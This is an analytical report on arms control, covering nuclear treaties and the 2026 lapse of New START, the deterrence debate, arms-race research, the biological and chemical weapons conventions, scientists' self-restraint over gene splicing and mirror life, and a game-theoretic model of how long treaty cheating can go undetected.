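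It is harder to say how much of the later fall the treaties caused. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, before any of the treaties between the superpowers, and had shrunk by a quarter by 1986, although no treaty had yet required a cut. World stockpiles fell fastest as the Cold War ended, partly because Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew short-range weapons in 1991 without a treaty. The campaign group ControlAI argues in *Cold War to Code War* that the SALT agreements did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but paved the way for treaties that did. That is plausible, since negotiators learned how to count missiles and check the count, but improving relations could also explain both the treaties and the cuts.

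The case for the NPT is stronger. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. Besides the five nuclear-weapon states the NPT recognizes, they are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which joined and then left. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and signed the treaty. The NPT now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits it with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

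But many of the countries that signed had never wanted a bomb, so their restraint is weak evidence that the treaty worked. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each country was to join. It still found that ratifying the treaty made a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. American pressure also helped. In the 1970s, the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to give up their weapons work. Kennedy's figure was also a politician's warning, and may have been too pessimistic from the start.

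### Arms control in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending more than fifty years in which successive agreements limited American and Russian long-range forces, as *After New START* (2026) describes. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, and the US government's compliance report for 2024 found that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

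President Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump at first called this a good idea but never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Trump wanted a new and better treaty instead. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. China's disarmament ambassador refused to join negotiations "at this stage" and said that the two countries with the biggest arsenals should cut first.

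That left a tacit limit, the lowest level of cooperation. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could add them faster. This gives Washington a selfish reason not to start. But neither side can now check the other through the treaty, and Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces* that outside analysts have also lost the official figures the treaty provided.

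Restraint may partly reflect production problems. The next American land-based missile is at least four years late, and Russia's is more than eight years late. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world's usable stockpile rose by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, to 9,745. The overall total fell only because the United States and Russia were still dismantling retired warheads. SIPRI expects new weapons to outpace this dismantling soon. China has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, though even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile.

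In May, the five-yearly NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted that the document say Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president never put the text to a decision. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on how to run future reviews.

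The five recognised nuclear powers cooperated only in removing specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The treaty remains in force, and its members will hold the next review in 2031.

On 19 November, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), contains two sentences about nuclear weapons and rather more about oil and international courts. The leaders repeated an old formula, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised talks on how to lower nuclear risks and stop the weapons from spreading. They did not agree to cut, freeze or inspect anything, and they set no date for the talks.

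Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022. They also named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal, which the Shenzhen text omits. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the 2022 statement. A month before the summit, Moscow saw no basis for resuming strategic talks with Washington, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). By December 2026, no arms negotiations had begun.

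The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis considers the promised dialogue the only new element. In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) suggests using it to discuss a pledge by each leader to stay at or below New START's limit of 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. By the latest available figures, the United States has 659, Russia 540 and China about 492, so none would have to make cuts, and the countries could check the numbers by satellite. Like SALT I, the pledge wouldn't limit warheads. Lewis accepts this gap because he wants the pledge mainly to buy time for talks.

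### Did deterrence keep the peace?

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, thought that nuclear weapons had kept the peace. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that leaders start conventional wars because they expect to win without losing too much, and that they are often wrong. He thought they were much less likely to make that mistake about a nuclear war. Even a leader who expected to destroy nearly all of an enemy's missiles would have to worry that the few left could destroy several cities, and no gain would justify that loss. Deterrence therefore requires only a small force that can survive an attack, not fine calculation or equal numbers. Waltz even welcomed the slow spread of nuclear weapons, because he expected them to make new owners cautious too.

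The long peace between the superpowers fits this theory. They confronted each other over Berlin and Cuba and armed opposite sides in other countries' wars, but never fought a war with each other. In earlier centuries, great powers with that many quarrels usually went to war.

But other things changed in 1945 as well. John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the memory of the Second World War and the superpowers' satisfaction with what they already held would have kept the peace without the bomb. Comparisons across many countries haven't settled the matter. Rauchhaus found in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) that two nuclear-armed states were less likely to go to war with each other. Bell and Miller reanalysed the data in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) and found no significant difference. There are few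 pairs of nuclear-armed states, so a single war, such as the one between India and Pakistan in 1999, makes a large difference to the results.

India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025. SIPRI reports that India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. The end of the fighting fits Waltz's argument, but it is at least as striking that one nuclear power bombed another's likely nuclear bases.

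Scott Sagan, another political scientist, thought that Waltz had paid too much attention to leaders and too little to the organisations that look after the weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan searched American military records for accidents and false alarms. Nuclear forces had never had an accidental detonation or launch, so they seemed a hard test for a pessimistic view of safety, but Sagan found a long series of close calls. In systems this complicated, small faults combine in unexpected ways, and extra safety devices can create new faults. The people in charge also have reasons to hide mistakes, so the organisation learns slowly.

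Three incidents show what Sagan had in mind:

- On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. They didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, until a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm him. Other Soviet submariners have disputed parts of this account.
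- On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Within minutes, officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found nothing. A simulated attack meant for training had got into the live system.
- On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Petrov later said that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would probably have reported an attack.

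A defender of Waltz can reply that nobody fired in any of these cases, as his theory predicts, because officers who know what a nuclear war means look for reasons to disbelieve an alarm. Even if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would have had to believe it and choose to launch. Fear of retaliation does encourage this care, but it can't prevent a launch by someone who believes the enemy has already fired. B-59's captain, out of contact with Moscow, may have been close to believing that.

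Deterrence can also make accidents more likely. A government that wants to be sure of retaliating keeps some missiles ready to fire at short notice, which leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert today. A small, protected force of the kind Waltz described would need fewer warheads on alert, but the superpowers never chose to rely on one.

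### Do arms races lead to war?

The nuclear race is only one case, so political scientists have also studied conventional races. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He counted two states as racing if both had raised military spending unusually fast over the ten years before the dispute. Twenty-three of the 28 disputes between racing states led to war, compared with only three of the other 71.

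Much of Wallace's unusually lopsided result came from how he counted. He treated each pair of countries in the two world wars as a separate case, so a single war could supply several examples. Paul Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, combined these pairs and changed the test for a race, requiring both sides' spending to have grown by at least 8% a year over the previous three years. With these changes, the effect almost disappeared.

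| Study | Disputes between racing states | Share that led to war | Other disputes | Share that led to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1816–1965 | 28 | 82% | 71 | 4% |
| Diehl, 1816–1970 | 12 | 25% | 74 | 14% |

Diehl's 25% figure is based on 12 disputes, three of which led to war, so one more or one fewer war would have changed it by about eight percentage points. Ten of the 13 wars he counted began without an arms race.

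Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) re-examined disputes between major powers, extending the period to 1993 and comparing different ways of measuring an arms race. Disputes between racing states were still more likely to become wars, though the link was much weaker than the one Wallace found. Many racing states whose dispute ended peacefully were at war with each other within five years. Her *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (1998) allowed for other causes of war, such as quarrels over territory. It found that arms build-ups still made war more likely and that nuclear weapons made it less likely.

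All these studies begin with disputes, which creates a selection problem. Imagine 100 pairs of states that race and 100 that don't. Racing frightens most of the first group into avoiding serious disputes, so only 20 pairs have one, and eight of those go to war. In the second group, 60 pairs have a serious dispute and 12 go to war. A researcher who looks only at disputes will find that racing doubles the risk that a dispute leads to war, from 20% to 40%, even though the racing group had fewer wars overall, eight compared with 12.

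*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) avoided this by starting with long-standing rivals and looking for arms races whether or not a dispute followed. It found that races made disputes and wars more likely. This is the best evidence of the four that arms races are dangerous, but it can't rule out that states arm because they expect a war. For example, Britain rearmed in the late 1930s because Hitler was dangerous, and if it hadn't, the war might have come anyway and gone worse.

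The comparison is even weaker for nuclear weapons, because nearly all the wars between major powers in these samples happened before 1945, when the winner of a war could expect to survive it. The longest nuclear race ended peacefully, as Waltz would predict, but one case isn't enough to tell whether nuclear races usually end that way.

### Agreements, deterrence and luck

Agreements deserve most of the credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, though American protection and pressure also helped. They deserve less credit for the reduction in arsenals, since the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for having so many warheads. But the treaties between Washington and Moscow did give each side a way to know what weapons the other had, which restraint alone could not have done.

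Deterrence has probably done more than treaties to prevent a deliberate nuclear attack since 1945. The superpowers survived the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous of the Cold War, before they had any treaty limiting their arsenals. But deterrence does much less to explain why accidents did not lead to war, since the outcome sometimes depended on who was on duty. It is unclear how large a part luck played, because nobody knows how likely each near miss was to end in war.

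Eighty years of survival don't supply the answer. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, or for 77 years. If the chance of nuclear war were the same every year, which it surely wasn't, the odds of getting through that period without one would be:

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 2% |

The record therefore counts heavily against a yearly risk of 5%, but it favours 0.1% over 1% by only two to one. Someone who began with good reasons to believe either figure should barely change their mind. (If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to do the sum, but most such wars would leave survivors, so this distorts the count less than it would for a deadlier technology.)

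The lack of large wars of any kind is no more conclusive. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, Aaron Clauset (2018) examined wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that long quiet periods are common even if the underlying risk never changes. The peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before statistics alone could distinguish it from such a period.

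No one can rerun the Cold War without the treaties or without the bomb to see what difference either made. But the difference between the two lowest figures in the table matters a great deal for the future. At 1% a year, the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years is 63%, compared with about 10% at 0.1% a year.

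## What do biological and chemical weapons and scientists' own restraint show?

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, partly because the explosive material is hard to make and the plants that make it are hard to hide. Biological and chemical weapons are easier to make, and at least one religious sect has attacked people with both. Governments have banned both kinds of weapon outright, but only the chemical weapons ban has inspectors. Biologists have sometimes held back from experiments that no law forbade.

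### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. In April 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Members may not develop, make, store or pass on germs or toxins of types or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. The treaty doesn't ban particular germs, since a laboratory needs live anthrax to test an anthrax vaccine. Whether the work is legal depends on its purpose, which nobody can determine by examining the germs alone.

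A British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons research and included a way to investigate complaints. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both from the final text. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors, and the United States thought the weapons had too little military value for cheating to matter much. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Only Russia has made such a complaint, in 2022, with an unfounded accusation about laboratories in Ukraine.

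### How Biopreparat grew under the treaty

The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since 1928. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, it decided sometime between 1969 and 1971 to build a much larger programme based on genetic engineering, just as the United States was destroying its own biological weapons. Much of the programme belonged to Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that also made real medicines and vaccines. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under civilian cover, as well as five military sites. At one institute with 4,200 staff, only about 30 people had clearance to know that the work was meant for attack.

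Zilinskas traces the decision largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology was far behind the West's, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed a crank who rejected genetics. Military money could pay for it to catch up. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the party leadership would never fund ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. The other man, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the existing programme and had to answer colleagues who saw no need for biological weapons when the country had so many nuclear missiles.

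Both could argue that the Americans were still working on germ weapons in secret, and the KGB told weapons scientists the same thing. In August 1972, a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres, and the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. American intelligence had also used double agents to suggest that secret work continued, though no known Soviet document shows that this influenced the decision.

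Genuine American restraint failed to reassure the Soviet Union, much as one would expect in a security dilemma. Inspections might have helped, but perhaps not enough. Zilinskas thinks senior Soviet intelligence officers must have known the restraint was real, and that their agencies habitually exaggerated American threats because this brought in money for weapons.

The Soviet biological weapons programme came to light slowly. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat and kept to that story for more than a decade. In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments confronted Moscow privately, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.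 He promised to let Western visitors into the military institutes, but the Russian defence ministry kept them out. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia's official position has been that the whole programme was defensive.

### The search for a way to check

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it was too weak to catch a determined cheat, yet intrusive enough to expose companies' trade secrets and the country's defences against biological weapons.

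Both complaints had some force. The same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and staff can clean it before visitors arrive. When Western experts first toured Biopreparat sites in 1991, their hosts lied to them, and the experts knew what to ask only because Pasechnik had told their governments so much. But the protocol's supporters didn't promise that it would catch everyone. Regular visits would have forced a programme with dozens of sites and tens of thousands of staff to hide far more, which would at least have taken more effort.

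Members didn't seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the text of its report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The text would create two new bodies, one to review science and one to promote cooperation, but delegates were still deciding what future talks on verification should cover, so the treaty was still far from having an inspection system. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

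The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the rest. In a message to the delegates, Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that the convention, which has been in force for more than 50 years, still provides no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

### A ban with inspectors

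The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, is much stricter. Each member declares any chemical weapons it has, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the weapons being destroyed and, in most years, make more than 200 routine visits to the civilian plants.

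A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused government can hide unrelated secrets but can't refuse the inspection. The organisation's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. On paper, this is one of the strongest inspection rights in any arms treaty, but no member has ever used it. A government would look foolish if its accusation were wrong, and even a correct accusation might reveal how its spies had found out.

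In July 2023, the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, and the OPCW (2023) confirmed that all 72,304 tonnes declared by its members had been destroyed. But the Journal reported at the time that some states were believed to keep secret reserves. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Syria's case shows that the convention can remove a large chemical stockpile, but also that a member can still use chemical weapons after joining. In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships took away during the country's civil war. But in 2017 investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW found the Syrian government responsible for a new sarin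 attack, on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, which countries can keep in any quantity because they need it to clean drinking water.

The OPCW set up its own team to identify attackers, and in 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for using chemical weapons. After President Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors learned of more than 100 sites that might have been linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. Assad's government had declared 27. The inspectors had been right for years that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not force Assad to complete it.

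### When researchers stop themselves

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, one with tumour viruses and one that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance.

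As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and some experiments could use only bacteria too weak to survive outside it. The US government turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them within a few years as the feared dangers did not appear.

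Asilomar was a fairly easy case for restraint. The pause lasted about seven months, few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public grants they could lose. The scientists also gave up very little, since they expected to resume. Within a decade the technique was producing insulin for sale. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Meanwhile, Biopreparat was setting out to make disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which was close to what the 1974 letter had asked everyone to postpone.

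The warning about "mirror life" came much earlier in the technology's development. Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), 38 scientists argued that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They acknowledged that their analysis was uncertain but feared harm on a scale that nobody could reverse. They recommended that nobody create such organisms unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

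Other scientists responded quickly. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement, as two of the original authors report in Think Global Health. The same call was repeated at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026) found no research group known to be pursuing mirror organisms, though the EU, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

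The harder question is which steps towards a mirror organism to forbid. Single mirror molecules can't reproduce, and some may make long-lasting medicines. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) therefore doesn't treat them as a major concern, but it reports that some scientists would ban one key piece of a mirror cell's machinery. *Mirror Life* (2025) notes that Nature ran a commentary in September 2025 on whether even research on mirror molecules should stop. At a Geneva panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), one speaker favoured a few narrow prohibitions over a sweeping global framework. The panel also discussed who funds the warnings, since much of the recent campaigning has links to philanthropies concerned with existential risk. It is fair to ask whose priorities shape the debate, but the source of funding doesn't determine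 whether the biology is right.

So far the scientists have given up making mirror organisms, which probably can't be built for at least ten years and which WHO thinks would bring few benefits. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror organism made as a weapon, but not one made out of curiosity. Nobody yet knows whether the scientists' consensus would hold if a discovery made mirror organisms cheap to build or profitable.

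### Why the results differ

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Gene splicing in 1974 | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military usefulness | Doubtful for most armies | Some, mainly against people without masks | Unclear | None obvious |
| Ease of hiding | High | Lower for large stocks | High, but scientists wanted to publish | Unclear |
| Who could do it | Many states and perhaps small groups | Many states and some small groups | A small number of laboratories | Nobody yet |
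| Commercial value of related work | High | High | High within a decade | Some for molecules, little for organisms |
| Moral stigma | Strong | Strong | Little | Growing among biologists |

Low military usefulness helps explain why governments agreed to ban biological and chemical weapons. It can't explain why only the chemical ban has inspectors, since gas is probably more useful than germs on a battlefield. A better explanation is that biological weapons are easier to hide. An army needs tonnes of gas and has to store it somewhere, but it can grow a stock of germs from a small sample when it wants one.

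Timing and commercial interests also mattered. Diplomats finished the chemical treaty in 1992, after Moscow had begun to allow inspectors into the country. Chemical companies had helped design the inspections, and they had reason to want their governments to join because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. Many American drug and biotechnology companies opposed routine visits under the 2001 protocol because a new microbe can be a firm's most valuable secret.

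Stigma didn't stop the Soviet Union from developing biological weapons or Syria from developing chemical ones, but it led both governments to lie about them. As Zilinskas notes, a secret weapon can't deter anyone, so Moscow gave up one of the main military benefits of having it. Because there are so few cases and most of these factors changed together, nobody can say how much each one contributed.

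### Did states give up only weapons they did not want?

Sceptics of arms control often say that governments ban only what they have no use for. Nixon kept thousands of nuclear warheads when he renounced biological weapons, which his government had concluded were not militarily useful. An editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, also called the American chemical stockpile "obsolete".

The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons but still ran some 50 secret sites for its biological weapons programme, which suggests that it wanted these weapons too. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and a colleague that they expected the military to use germs against Americans who had survived a nuclear war, or against China, whose huge population worried Soviet planners. However, none of these scientists had clearance to see the actual plans. The programme also grew partly because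 Ovchinnikov wanted research money, so the generals wanted the weapons less than its size suggests.

But the Soviet case weakens the sceptics' argument less than it first appears to. It shows that at least one state wanted germ weapons, but that state kept them despite the treaty. The case is therefore evidence against the claim that a treaty can make a government give up something it values.

India is a better example. It had denied having chemical weapons, but it declared about 1,000 tonnes when it joined the convention and had destroyed them all by 2009. Its neighbour Pakistan joined too. A sceptic can answer that India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and so had less need of chemical weapons. Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons only weeks after using some of them, but it did so under threat of attack and apparently kept some.

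Whether a state wants a weapon can also depend on whether its rival has one. A government that wants gas only because its neighbour has it is in a stag hunt, and a treaty with good inspections can give it the confidence to disarm. A government that wants gas whatever its neighbour does will cheat when it thinks it can. The Soviet leadership may have included some people who feared a hidden American programme and others who saw a chance to get ahead while the Americans had stopped. Inspections in the United States could have reassured the first group, but only inspections in the Soviet Union could have hindered the second.

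### Accidents and small groups

For most of the nuclear age, the main fear has been that a government would decide to fire, perhaps because of a false alarm. An accident with germs can cause harm without any such decision. In 1937, a Soviet weapons scientist named Abram Berlin unknowingly caught plague while working on a vaccine, travelled to Moscow to report on his progress and infected two other people. All three died, and Zilinskas credits the health authorities' quick action with preventing an epidemic. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the Sverdlovsk leak killed only people who breathed the spores. A leak of something as contagious as smallpox could have spread much further.

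The threat of retaliation doesn't prevent such accidents, and the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't address them when the research is peaceful. In 1978, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham caught the disease and died, more than three years after Britain ratified the treaty. Adamala and colleagues note that accidents still happen with some regularity, even in high-security laboratories.

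The nuclear record also offers little evidence about the danger from small groups, because no private group has built an atomic bomb. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but used a harmless vaccine strain. Two years later, it released sarin on the city's underground and killed 13 people. The sect had plenty of money and trained scientists, so its failure with anthrax suggests that germ weapons are harder to make than alarming accounts imply. But in 2001, someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists and killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on vaccines at an army laboratory. Ivins killed himself before any trial, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from.

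Restraint is harder to maintain when more people must exercise it, even if nearly all of them are responsible. Suppose two rival states each have a 1% chance of breaking an agreement in any year. The chance that both keep it for a year is about 98%. Now suppose 500 laboratories could do the forbidden work, and each has only a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule in a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is about 61% (0.999^500). In 2015, an international meeting of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies. Nearly everyone in the field held back, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first ones.

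A court sent He Jiankui to prison, but punishment is little use against something that can multiply and spread. The remaining option is to limit how many people could make such a thing. Adamala and colleagues want anyone who tries to make mirror bacteria to face several difficult, expensive and slow steps, and they want governments to act before the first one exists. They expect that once someone had made even a version that could live only in a laboratory, others could copy the method and remove the safeguards fairly easily.

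## Why are arms agreements rare, and what makes them hold?

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts only about 225 formal arms control agreements between states since 1713. That is fewer than one a year worldwide, and only slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Rivals who could save money and reduce danger by limiting their weapons usually don't.

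### What enemies have in common

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that enemies have good reasons to cooperate over weapons. Both sides want to avoid a war that starts by accident or out of panic, to make war less destructive if it does come, and to spend less on preparing for it. They counted any military cooperation that serves these aims as arms control, even if nobody gives up a weapon. A hotline counts, and letting the enemy see what you have can too. They also pointed out that rivals who know very little about each other have "strong motivations to err on the upward side" when they decide how much to build (quoted in *To Arms Control or Not*, 2010).

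Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, thought these shared interests weren't enough. His paradox, from *House of Cards* (1992), is that arms control is available only when states least need it. States that might fight each other won't give up the weapons they expect to use, so the states willing to give them up are those that already pose little danger to each other. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that Gray helped to found, still defends this view. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) defends it too, arguing that the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its rivals want to upset it, so no meaningful agreement can suit both sides.

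Some evidence supports Gray. The deepest nuclear cuts came as the Cold War was ending. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, which compares 22 cases since the First World War, finds that limits on national forces are more likely to fail between great-power rivals.

But Gray's paradox leaves out governments that aren't sure what their rival wants. Vaynman argues that this doubt makes many agreements possible. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat won't bother to negotiate, and one that is 90% sure its rival would behave well can manage with an informal understanding. When either government's confidence drops closer to 50%, a treaty becomes more attractive. The suspicious government may now accept one with strict inspections, while the trusting one may want some simple reporting. Political upheaval in the rival country often creates the doubt. In September 1987, President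 Reagan's officials were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles at home. The two governments signed the INF Treaty that December.

Rivals can also sign arms agreements to gain an advantage. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes agreements that aim at disarmament, at stability and at advantage, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three at once in the ABM Treaty. *To Arms Control or Not* describes an earlier example from the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States proposed that both superpowers scrap obsolete bombers. The United States would have scrapped more of its own aircraft than the Soviet Union would have, but its lead would have grown.

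Hostility alone also doesn't predict who will negotiate. *To Arms Control or Not* compares the American and Soviet nuclear race, in which the two sides talked for decades, with the 19th-century naval race between Britain and France, in which they never discussed limits. It attributes the difference to the superpowers' habit of treating arms as part of their wider diplomacy, though two cases can't establish much. Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* summarises a larger statistical analysis by Tobias Risse, who finds that rivalry with another major power doesn't substantially change a major power's support for arms control, because it raises the benefits as well as the costs. However, supporting arms control is much easier than agreeing on a treaty.

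Jervis argues in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that if arms control is mainly meant to prevent war, any theory of it must rest on a theory of what causes war. Gray's paradox is strongest if wars are fought for conquest, but if they happen because both sides are afraid, even bitter enemies may find an agreement worth signing.

### How long can a cheat go unnoticed?

Without an enforcer, each side keeps an agreement only if it expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a cheater mainly loses the other side's future restraint. Suppose that in each round, which might be a year, a side gets T = 5 if it cheats while the other complies, R = 3 if both comply and P = 1 if both cheat. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff next year counts for 90% of the same payoff today, and a payoff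 the year after counts for 81%.

A state that keeps the agreement for good receives

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

which is 3/0.1, or 30. Now suppose that the other side takes k rounds to discover cheating, and then defects permanently. The cheat receives T for k rounds and P from then on:

T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k × P/(1 − δ)

Restraint holds if this is no more than R/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

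δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, detection can take up to six rounds.

| Rounds before discovery | Value of cheating | Value of keeping the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 30 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 30 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 30 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 30 |
| Never discovered | 50 | 30 |

The time limit for discovering cheating depends heavily on the payoffs and on how patient the governments are. If T rises from 5 to 9, the other side has to discover the cheating within two rounds, and if T is 30, even one round is too long. With the original payoffs, a δ of 0.95 allows thirteen rounds, but a δ of 0.7 allows only one. A government that expects to lose power next year may therefore be a poor partner, even if it is sincere.

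The formula doesn't include S, the payoff to a state that holds back while the other side cheats, because the cheater doesn't bear that loss. But S matters a great deal to a state deciding whether to sign.

The formula also assumes that the victim responds as soon as it discovers a violation, but a delayed response benefits the cheater as much as delayed detection does. The National Institute for Public Policy complains that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 but didn't leave until 2019.

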